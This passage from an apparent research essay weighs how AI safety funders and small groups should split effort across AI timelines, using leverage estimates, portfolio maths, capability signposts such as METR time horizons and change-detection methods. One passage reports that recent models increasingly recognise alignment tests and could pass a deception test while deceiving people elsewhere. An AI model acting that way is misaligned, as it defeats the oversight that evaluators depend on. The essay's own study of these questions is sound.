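Even someone who knew the right probability for each timeline would have to decide how to divide effort, because an hour of work may achieve more in some futures than in others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline comes true. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

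Many people give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify. If AI arrives soon, few others will have had time to work on the problem, so each person matters more. The risk of an AI takeover is probably higher too, so there is more risk to reduce. Safety researchers also know today's companies and officials, and could lose that access if a government took over AI development or China took the lead. Work aimed at 2027 is often still useful in 2035, but a ten-year project won't help if AI arrives in 2027. People can also put off long-term work until they know they have time.

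That last claim is only partly true, because some work has to start early to grow. Forethought reports that effective altruism, which supplies many of the safety field's staff and donors, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. By then researchers would also understand the problem better, institutions would probably have more time to react once AI began to improve itself, and funders could perhaps pay for AI systems to do safety research.

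How likely someone thinks catastrophe is can change which timelines they should work on. Someone who thinks it unlikely may believe that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, and should work on short timelines. If they think catastrophe is almost certain, they may believe that people survive mainly if AI arrives late, and should work on long timelines, where their effort might change the outcome.

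Taylor and MacAskill add a consideration that most of this debate leaves out. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the world that escapes it goes on to do well, so they multiply two quantities:

impact = (reduction in takeover risk) × (value of the future without a takeover)

Taylor estimated that the future would be 29% better if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, and MacAskill estimated 54%. Compared with automation by 2045, they estimated that automation by 2035 would make the future 93% and 58% better, respectively. Early automation makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power, while late automation makes it more likely that an authoritarian government leads.

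On these figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy staff who can start now plausibly meet this condition, but doubts that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. It tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, to focus on dates around 2045. Their work helps only if there is no takeover, which is more likely when there is more time to prepare.

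The numbers are guesses. Taylor's value for the 2035 future is four times MacAskill's, and they write that on another day they could easily have made estimates that favoured 2027. Their advice that funders and staff should aim at different dates is more robust, because it depends mostly on how fast each group can put resources to use.

### A worked split

Suppose a funder supports quick work, such as policy briefings, and slow work, such as training researchers. The funder considers the same three dates, this time for the arrival of AI that beats top experts. The leverage of quick work at each date is the risk it removes multiplied by the value of the future. Rough midpoints of the two estimates put that value at 1 for 2027, 1.4 for 2035 and 0.8 for 2045. Assume the risk removed is 2, 1 and 0.5 at those dates. As with the ten trainers, slow work is worth nothing if AI arrives in 2027 and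 twice as much as quick work if it arrives later.

| Arrival date | Leverage of quick work | Leverage of slow work | Probability before November | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 2.0 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 2035 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 50% | 31% |
| 2045 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 30% | 19% |

Multiplying each leverage by its probability and adding up gives 1.22 for quick work and 1.64 for slow work before November. If every grant were as useful as the last, the funder should put everything into slow work. But the tenth group to brief a legislator adds less than the first. Assume that each doubling of effort on either kind of work adds the same amount of value for that kind. If A and B are the totals for quick and slow work and x is the share that goes to quick work, the funder wants to maximize

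A · ln x + B · ln(1 − x),

which is highest when x = A / (A + B). The funder should therefore put 43% into quick work and 57% into slow work.

In August Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance of such AI by the end of 2027, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, so 20% is a fair starting point. The new figure of 50% is the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November. It may be high, since Mowshowitz gives even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less than a 50% chance. The table splits the remaining probability between the later dates in the same proportion as before. The totals become 1.51 and 1.03, and the share of quick work rises to 60%.

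The probability of arrival in 2027 has risen by 30 points, and the share for quick work has risen by 17. If the probability were 35% instead of 50%, quick work would get 51%, and at 65% it would get 70%. A funder who backed only the better option would have moved every grant from slow to quick work as the probability passed 34%. Near that point, a small error in the forecast could put every grant into the wrong kind of work. Leverage matters less than the probabilities. If all three dates had the same leverage, the share for quick work would have risen from 38% to 50%.

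The spread has a price. If AI does arrive in 2027, the 40% of effort still in slow work will have achieved nothing.

### Plans that rest on different conditions

A plan can fail even if its timeline is right. If each step needs a different condition to hold, one false condition makes the whole plan fail. A critic of the AI companies' safety plans counted eight such conditions in Google's April 2025 plan, without listing them all. If each were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all eight hold would be only 43%.

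The critic calls for "breadth-first" plans, whose parts rest on different conditions so that some work when others fail. Three independent measures, each with a 50% chance of working, would give an 88% chance that at least one works. Google's plan already has some breadth, since the company tries to train its models not to pursue the wrong goals and separately tries to limit the damage if a model does so anyway. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher went further by asking how people could reach a good outcome from each of four possible futures.

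The 88% is too optimistic if the conditions tend to fail together. Suppose a field pays for a campaign for a federal law in 2027 and also trains young officials who might write a better one in 2035. It has spread its effort over time, but both projects need a federal government willing to regulate. Some work inside the companies, in California or in China would protect the field better. A funder could use the RAND planners' method to check that no single mistaken assumption would ruin most of its grants.

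### How a group of ten fits in

Ten people can't spread their effort over three dates and several governments, and would do better to specialize. The worked split is based on the assumption that the first bit of effort is the most valuable. That is wrong for a small group, because half a person's time on policy may be too little to get a meeting with a legislator, and a course with two teachers may not run.

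Only the field as a whole needs to spread its effort over all timelines, however. People who share a forecast can reasonably choose different work. An employee of an AI company should probably concentrate on the next year or two, and a school pupil on the 2030s. A funder with a hundred grantees can keep 43% of its money in quick work and 57% in slow work without asking any grantee to do both.

The funder can also adjust the split by changing which grants it renews, so that few people have to change jobs, but this takes time. If grants last three years and end at an even pace, slow grants worth 19% of the total will end in the coming year. Moving 17 points would take more than ten months, until about October 2027, even if the funder replaced every expiring slow grant with quick work. A funder who takes arrival in 2027 seriously therefore needs money in reserve.

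It is also unclear how the field divides its effort now. Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on AI arriving early, though he admits that the full portfolio is hard to know. A reader disagreed, pointing out that research on problems other than alignment almost never asks how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Jurkovic's complaint about slow work supports the reader's view. Counting staff and grants by lead time would do much to settle the question, and any funder could start by counting its own.

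Another weakness of relying on funders is that many of them got their money from AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how exposed they are to a crash, such as an 80% fall in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years. AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation are important sources of money, and Chen suspects that other large donors also have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter thought the chance of a crash was "not that low." Another suggested that a crash might not matter, because funding would be worth much less if one happened.

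That is reasonable for quick work. But a crash is most likely if progress stalls, and in that case timelines would be long and slow work would be most valuable. The field could lose its money in the future it had been training people for. Donors could guard against this by selling some of their AI shares now and paying for long projects in advance. Anthropic has gone public since Chen wrote the questions, which should make it easier for its employees to do this.

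## Which capability milestones can be measured early and clearly enough

Every plan described so far depends on somebody noticing a change early enough to act on it. The trainers are waiting for a number from METR, and the funder's split moved by 17 points after one report about one company. These plans need reliable measurements, and the best-known measurement became less reliable in 2026.

### What a trigger has to do

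The trainers' rule could be triggered without changing which work is best. A trigger matters to their decision only if it moves p, the probability that the AI arrives within the lead time, past 1/2, where policy work becomes the better choice. A benchmark result that raises p from 20% to 25% is no reason to reassign five people.

The rule could also trigger too late, because the time METR takes to measure and publish adds to the trainers' four months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, each month of delay should lower the trigger by about 17%. If a figure takes three months to appear, the trigger should be about 42 hours instead of 74.

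People may dispute or distort the measurement. AI companies have reasons to distort it in either direction, because a high figure pleases investors and a low one keeps a company under thresholds that would oblige it to slow down, so someone independent of the companies should do the measuring. The result also has to be public, since trainers can act only on figures they can see and funders will want to know why staff have changed jobs.

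Finally, the trainers should be able to tell from the signpost if they were wrong. Under their plan, people go back to teaching if the horizon stalls, which works only because a stall would be visible.

No signpost has all of these properties, partly because they conflict. The evidence most relevant to the decision is inside the AI companies, where outsiders can see it least.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are quick to measure, public and independent of the AI companies, and they can show that a forecast was wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision of the measure, predicted that growth would return to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but it had not done so by November.

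The main weakness is precision. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon lies beyond the longest task, and METR's staff have to extend their curve past the data to find it. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks. Under METR's formula its 50% horizon is

8 × 4^(1/b) hours,

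where b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the horizon is 32 hours. If b is 0.6, it is 81 hours, and the trainers' rule fires. The short tasks reveal little about b, because the model completes almost all of them.

METR's confidence intervals were already wide in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to Zeroshot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours, according to Natural20's *The scariest chart in AI*. METR's later figure was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or thirteen months of progress at the current pace, which is more than three times the trainers' lead time.

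METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is narrower, but "or more" makes the figure a lower bound, and the trainers' plan relies on a central estimate. If METR published only lower bounds, a model with a true horizon of 100 hours might never trigger the trainers' rule.

Measured time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In January, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, rose from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes, while GPT-4's fell from five minutes to four, so the trend became steeper although neither model had changed.

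The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR's staff had moved to new, harder tasks, and on the coding and optimization tasks models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Writing harder tasks and measuring how long people need for them both take time. Having two people complete each of twenty 80-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, or two months for a team of ten. Models' time horizon would grow by nearly half in those two months.

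The trainers could partly avoid this problem by using the 80% horizon, which is shorter and so falls within the range the tasks cover. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post from 2026, called the old 50% measurement mostly saturated but put the best public models at a bit over an hour at 80% reliability. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which implies that b was about 0.6. If b stays there, a 50% horizon of 80 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about eight hours. Switching measures would give the trainers roughly another year before the same problem returned.

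Measuring a benchmark score more clearly would not make it more relevant to a decision about safety strategy. METR's *Notes* include a March finding that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a faster pace on three of four measures, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Junior researchers do a lot of this hard-to-check work.

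### AI research acceleration

The speed-up of AI research is more direct evidence of when AI could replace researchers. The best public estimate of it is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

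METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR credited perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

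The estimate depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that including the newest internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. If the trainers had set a trigger at 1.5, METR's main figure would have set it off but the 1.4 would not, so the rule would have to specify the analysis as well as the number.

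Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR was free to state its broad conclusions about risk, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

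METR had even less to work with in September, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview (METR, 2026). It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could then review and edit METR's text.

The assessment was also slow, as the public learned METR's estimate thirteen months after the faster pace began in October 2025. Surveying staff is quicker but much less reliable. In a May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for the wording of a later survey and the time people had spent answering it.

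People also use "speed-up" for several different quantities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how far apart they are. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If f is the share that comes from algorithms and compute grows as before, doubling the total pace requires algorithms to improve

1 + 1/f

times as fast, which is 2.5 to 3 times if f is between two thirds and a half. Algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, and Cotra, rounding to a range of 2 to 3, gets 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff informally report about twelve.

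In Cotra's model, the threefold speed-up of labour in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap corresponds to an overall speed-up of 1.4 to 1.5. The 1.7-fold contribution that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures exceeds that range, but the 1.2-fold low end falls below it. A trigger of "threefold" or "twofold" is ambiguous unless its author specifies the quantity being measured.

A single assessment can't show whether the pace later fell. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations about the same access as its own risk teams. If it did this every quarter with a fixed method, research acceleration would become the best trigger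 available to a group like the trainers.

### Perplexity

In late November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that AI companies instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Companies usually track its logarithm, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematics problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% to 47%.

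On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They favoured perplexity as the shared measure and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

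Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own loss curve and agreeing that loss is an excellent research tool. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company has this measure well before release and earlier than any other signpost here.

But loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which companies reward models for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on AECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149), according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply. A trigger set at a loss of 0.88 would have fired for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, the stronger model.

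Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference in OpenAI's perplexity figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to about six and a half hours between those two models. Anyone relying on perplexity would have thought progress had nearly stopped. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful, especially for comparing models within one family, and thinks the large improvement since GPT-5.3 is real. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits its private test sample is small.

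Kaplan also pointed out that companies can shift the number by changing what they train on or how they format the test. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. The most serious problem for a cap is that a company that reached the limit could shift its effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research.

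The trainers shouldn't move anybody because of a loss figure that one company measured on its own code. A sharp fall in that figure could still serve as their preparatory trigger, since drafting two briefings early does little harm if the alarm is false.

### Compute, revenue and incidents

Companies rarely publish their training compute, though it seems easy to count. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the training compute for Anthropic's models have typically been too high, and that algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains. A trigger based on compute would therefore have missed the speed-up that METR found.

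Revenue is harder to fake, because auditors check Anthropic's accounts now that it is a public company, and customers don't usually pay for AI that does nothing useful. But revenue lags capability, and fierce competition can push prices below what the work is worth. The growth rate can also mislead. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of the total.

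Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in persuade legislators better than any benchmark, but they make poor triggers for the trainers, who need to have briefings ready beforehand. A year without incidents also proves little, because dangerous capabilities can exist for some time before anyone misuses them or loses control of them.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Anyone subject to a fixed threshold has a reason to stop just below it, or to report that they have. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Even if nobody lies, small choices of method can decide which side of a threshold a company falls on when the estimate is uncertain.

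The models may also distort the result. Researchers writing in METR's *Notes* on 16 November used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looks fake. This is a serious problem for the trainers' other trigger, a working deception test, because a model that recognizes the test could pass it and still deceive people elsewhere.

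A company won't adjust its benchmark scores to influence ten trainers, but it might do so because of a regulator, and the trainers would then see distorted scores. They should prefer a signpost that regulators don't also use to decide what a company is allowed to do.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes an alternative from banking. Under the Basel III rules, regulators can make banks hold more capital when credit grows unusually fast compared with the economy. Mehta would similarly require more testing, more audits and slower deployment when AI capabilities surge. The requirement would depend on a trailing average over weeks to a few quarters, to match the speed of AI progress. If the requirement rises smoothly, a company gains little by reporting a slightly lower figure, and a single favorable result hardly changes an average.

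Averages respond slowly to sudden jumps, so Mehta would keep some fixed triggers. If a model crossed a threshold on a dangerous-capability test, controls would tighten at once. Otherwise, the public body in charge would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide what to require. The trainers' board could similarly promise to publish its reasons whenever the horizon passes the trigger and the board decides not to move anyone.

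The index has a flaw, however. Mehta starts from each model's "compute at risk":

effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems at the time. The most autonomous system always scores 1 on autonomy, even if it is far more autonomous than last year's. If every company's models become equally more autonomous, the product of the scores doesn't change. Mehta partly compensates for this by adding the rate of improvement on standard agent benchmarks. The proposal is still only a design, and Mehta describes the weights for outside testers' access as placeholders.

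The trainers already have a simple moving threshold in the formula that lowers their trigger as the doubling time d gets shorter. They could write the formula into the plan in place of "80 hours" and recalculate the trigger each quarter. But a rate is harder to measure than a level. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated a 90% acceleration on its capabilities index to April 2024, but a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The analysis included a model from November 2025, so it came out at least nineteen months after April 2024.

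The error is tolerable for a group with a short lead time. If d could be anything from three to five months, the trainers' trigger lies between 64 and 92 hours, a difference of two months at the current pace. With a lead time of a year, the trigger would lie between 10 and 30 hours, a difference of nearly six months. The plan should also fix the period over which the board calculates d, because otherwise anyone who wanted to delay the move could choose a period of slower progress.

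The baseline also needs to be specified. METR compared Anthropic's pace with a period that began in March 2024, just before progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in speed. Compared with the years before that, the same pace would look like a much larger speedup.

For now, the trainers' best option is to keep the time horizon at 80% reliability as their main trigger and add an outside assessment of research acceleration that uses a named method. The table rates each candidate trigger for a group like theirs.

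| Candidate | Bears on the decision | Early enough | Hard to dispute or game | Independent | Public | Can show an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Partly; real work lags behind | Yes, for public models | Partly; wide intervals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI research acceleration | Yes | Partly; thirteen months after the change | No; 1.1 to 2.9 by method | Partly; the company controls access | Conclusions only | Yes, if repeated |
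| Perplexity | Weakly; omits reinforcement learning | Yes, before release | No | No | When companies choose | Weakly |
| Training compute | Weakly | Yes, if published | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Weakly |
| Revenue | Partly; shows demand | No | Yes | Yes, where audited | Yes, for listed companies | Yes |
| Incidents | Yes, for legislators | No | No; severity is unclear | Sometimes | Partly | No |

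## When a switch pays under noisy evidence

The trainers' two best triggers are a time horizon at 80% reliability and an outside assessment of research acceleration, and both will sometimes be wrong. A model can do unusually well on the few long tasks in a test, or a company can keep its best model private. If the trainers switched on a false alarm, they would lose ten graduates and perhaps a good teacher, and if they ignored a true one, they would keep teaching a course that no longer matters. They can work out how convincing a reading must be before they switch by comparing these losses, using rough numbers for the value of their work.

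### Two futures and two kinds of work

Suppose timelines are either long or short, where short means that AI replaces human researchers before the next trainees have done much. The trainers can keep teaching, which is long-horizon work, or write policy briefings, which is quick work. The table gives the value of each option in arbitrary units.

| | If timelines are short | If timelines are long |
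|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon work | 1 | 10 |
| Quick work | 6 | 4 |

The simpler calculation earlier gave policy work the same value in both futures. In this one, quick work is worth more when timelines are short, and late trainees are still worth a little.

Let p be the probability that timelines are short. On average, long-horizon work is worth 10 − 9p and quick work is worth 4 + 2p. The two are equal when p is 6/11, or about 0.545. A group with no work under way should choose quick work above that figure and long-horizon work below it.

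The trainers are not starting from nothing, and changing course costs them something. If the switching cost is 1, a group that teaches should move to quick work only if

4 + 2p − 1 > 10 − 9p,

which means p above 7/11, or 0.636. A group that already does quick work should go back to teaching only if p falls below 5/11, or 0.455. Between 0.455 and 0.636, each group should carry on with whatever it is doing. Economists call this range a band of inaction. For a switching cost of c it runs from (6 − c)/11 to (6 + c)/11, so a cost of 5 or more would keep the group teaching even if it were certain that timelines were short.

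The band prevents repeated switching that loses more than it gains. If the trainers switched at 0.545 in both directions and their estimate moved back and forth between 0.5 and 0.6, each switch would lose 1 and gain at most 0.6.

### One milestone and one contrary sign

Suppose the trainers put the probability of short timelines at 0.4, so they teach. They then choose a milestone, such as a public time horizon of 80 hours by June 2027. They expect to see it 80% of the time if timelines are short and 20% of the time if timelines are long. If it appears, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

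(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.727.

The probability that switching is correct is 0.727, which is above the threshold of 0.636, so the group switches. About 27% of such switches will be false alarms. With a false alarm, the group loses 7, because it gets 4 − 1 instead of 10. With a correct switch, it gains 4, because it gets 6 − 1 instead of 1. The average gain from switching is 0.727 × 4 − 0.273 × 7, which is 1.

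Now suppose the group sees a sign that is half as likely under short timelines as under long ones, perhaps that the latest graduates found research jobs as easily as ever. The probability of short timelines falls to 0.571, and the group stays in quick work. A second, independent sign of the same strength would lower it to 0.4, below 0.455, and the group should return to teaching.

The order of the evidence matters too. If the contrary sign had come first, the probability would have dropped to 0.25 and then risen to 0.571 when the milestone appeared. It would never have passed 0.636, so the trainers would still be teaching. Two groups with the same evidence and the same beliefs could therefore be doing different work, and neither would gain by switching to the other's work.

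The same arithmetic gives the minimum strength of evidence for a trigger. A group that puts the probability of short timelines at 0.4 needs evidence at least 2.6 times as likely under short timelines as under long ones to pass 0.636. A group that starts at 0.2 needs evidence seven times as likely. The 80-hour milestone is only four times as likely, so it would raise that group's probability to 0.5. If half of the trainers' board starts at 0.4 and half at 0.2, its members should not expect to agree on one trigger.

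### What waiting is worth

At a probability of 0.4, the trainers' work is worth 6.4 on average if they teach whatever happens. If they instead watch for the milestone and switch when it appears, they gain an average of 1 in the 44% of cases where it does, so watching is worth 0.44. Knowing the timeline for certain would be worth 1.6, so watching for the milestone provides a little over a quarter of the value of certainty.

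That figure assumes the observation arrives immediately. Let f be the share of the useful period that has passed by the time it arrives. Once the milestone has appeared, quick work beats teaching by 2 over a whole period, and by 2(1 − f) over what remains. The observation is then worth

0.44 × (1 − 2f).

The value of the evidence falls to 0.22 if it arrives a quarter of the way through the period, and to zero if it arrives halfway through. For example, if the decisions the trainers hope to influence will be over in a year, a METR figure published in three months is worth half as much to them as one published today, and one published in six months is worth nothing.

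Waiting can be worthwhile even for a group that has passed the switching point. At a probability of 0.65, switching today is worth 4.30 and teaching regardless is worth 4.15. Waiting for the observation and switching only if the milestone appears is worth 5.74 − 2.18f, where f is the fraction of the period that passes before the observation. Waiting is therefore better if the observation comes before about two thirds of the period has passed. The table gives the probability above which a group should stop waiting and switch.

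| Share of the period gone when the observation arrives | Switch without waiting above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.875 |
| A quarter | 0.766 |
| Half | 0.689 |
| Three quarters | 0.636 |

The table treats delay as equally harmful in both futures, but three months are a much larger share of the time left if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. Counting the delay only under short timelines lowers the second figure slightly, to 0.757. A bigger problem is that METR will always have another figure coming next quarter, so a group that waits for each one must count the whole delay, not just the next three months.

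Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) works out a fuller version of this for a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product moves at random. The firm should have one trigger price for entering and a lower one for leaving. The entry trigger is higher than running costs plus interest on the cost of entry, and the exit trigger is lower than running costs minus interest on the cost of leaving. For the trainers, covering the costs of a move puts the trigger at 0.636. The value of being able to wait raises it further, to 0.766 if the next observation is a quarter of a period away.

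Dixit found a significant gap between the entry and exit triggers even when entry and exit cost little. Real companies seem to behave this way. According to Dixit's *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), they invest only when prices are well above long-run average cost and stay in business through long periods of losses.

Later work on Dixit's result is mixed on how wide the gap should be. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* confirms that it tends to widen as the cost of moving rises, but also shows that the effect of more volatility can depend on its source. When shocks are more persistent, even well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave. A safety group should likewise respond more readily to a lasting change in the pace of AI than to a temporary shift in one forecaster's estimates. *Reverse Hysteresis* (Weeds, 1999) found an exception for research projects with unpredictable outcomes. A firm may do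 best to abandon such a project quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while it still expects a profit. A band of inaction therefore does not justify continuing every struggling research project.

### A small trial

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) adds a middle option for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can pay the full cost now, pay less for a pilot, or do nothing until it knows more. It can still decide against adoption after waiting or running a pilot, but only the pilot helps it learn about its own organization and makes a later adoption work better.

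For the trainers, a pilot could be one person spending a day a week on briefings. Suppose it halves the cost of moving the five, from 1 to 0.5. The trainers will need to move them only if the milestone appears, so the expected saving is 0.44 × 0.5, or 0.22. Any pilot that costs less than that is worth running. The preparatory trigger at 40 hours applies the same idea later, and on these numbers the trainers need not wait for it.

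### Many readings and quickest detection

The milestone was a single reading, but METR publishes a figure for many new models. Each figure may fall a little above or below the old trend by chance, and the trainers need to tell when the trend itself has changed. Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. The aim is to detect a change as soon as possible after it happens while limiting the rate of false alarms (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*).

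Methods for detecting a change from noisy measurements began in factories. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when one measurement fell outside fixed limits. They ignored earlier measurements, so they could be very slow to reveal a small, lasting fault. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence across measurements, a method now called the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM.

Each reading is more likely under either the old state of affairs or the new one. The logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods measures how strongly it favours a change. The user adds these logarithms together, resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold h. Suppose the noise is normal and the change would raise the average by one standard deviation. If xₙ is the nth reading in standard deviations above the old average, the total is

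Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + xₙ − 1/2).

For readings of 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.1, the total is 0, 0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.7 and 3.3. No single reading would be convincing, and two of the last four are close to ordinary, but the total retains most of the evidence. Without the reset to zero, a long quiet spell would build up a large negative total that a real change would first have to cancel.

Gary Lorden, whose early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, put the trade between false alarms and delay into numbers in 1971. If the user sets h to ln γ, the average time before a false alarm is at least γ readings. The delay after a real change is then about

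ln γ / I

readings, where I is the average evidence in one reading taken after the change. For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 1/2. If the trainers accept one false alarm per hundred readings, h is ln 100, or 4.6, and they need about nine readings to detect the change.

Lorden measured delay in the worst case, over every possible date of the change and every possible run of earlier readings. When false alarms are kept rare, no other rule does appreciably better by this measure, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that none does better at all. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues also explain in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) that the worst case is needed because, for a given rate of false alarms, no single rule gives the shortest delay for every possible date of the change.

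The delay depends much more on the size of the shift than on the false alarm rate. Accepting one false alarm per thousand readings instead of one per hundred adds fewer than five readings to the delay. Halving the shift quadruples the delay to about 37 readings, and doubling it cuts the delay to two or three. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the shift was a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the data, and their rule took about 500 readings to detect it. Lorden's figure for false alarms is cautious. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms for a chart with h at 5 that detects both rises and falls, whereas e⁵ is only 148.

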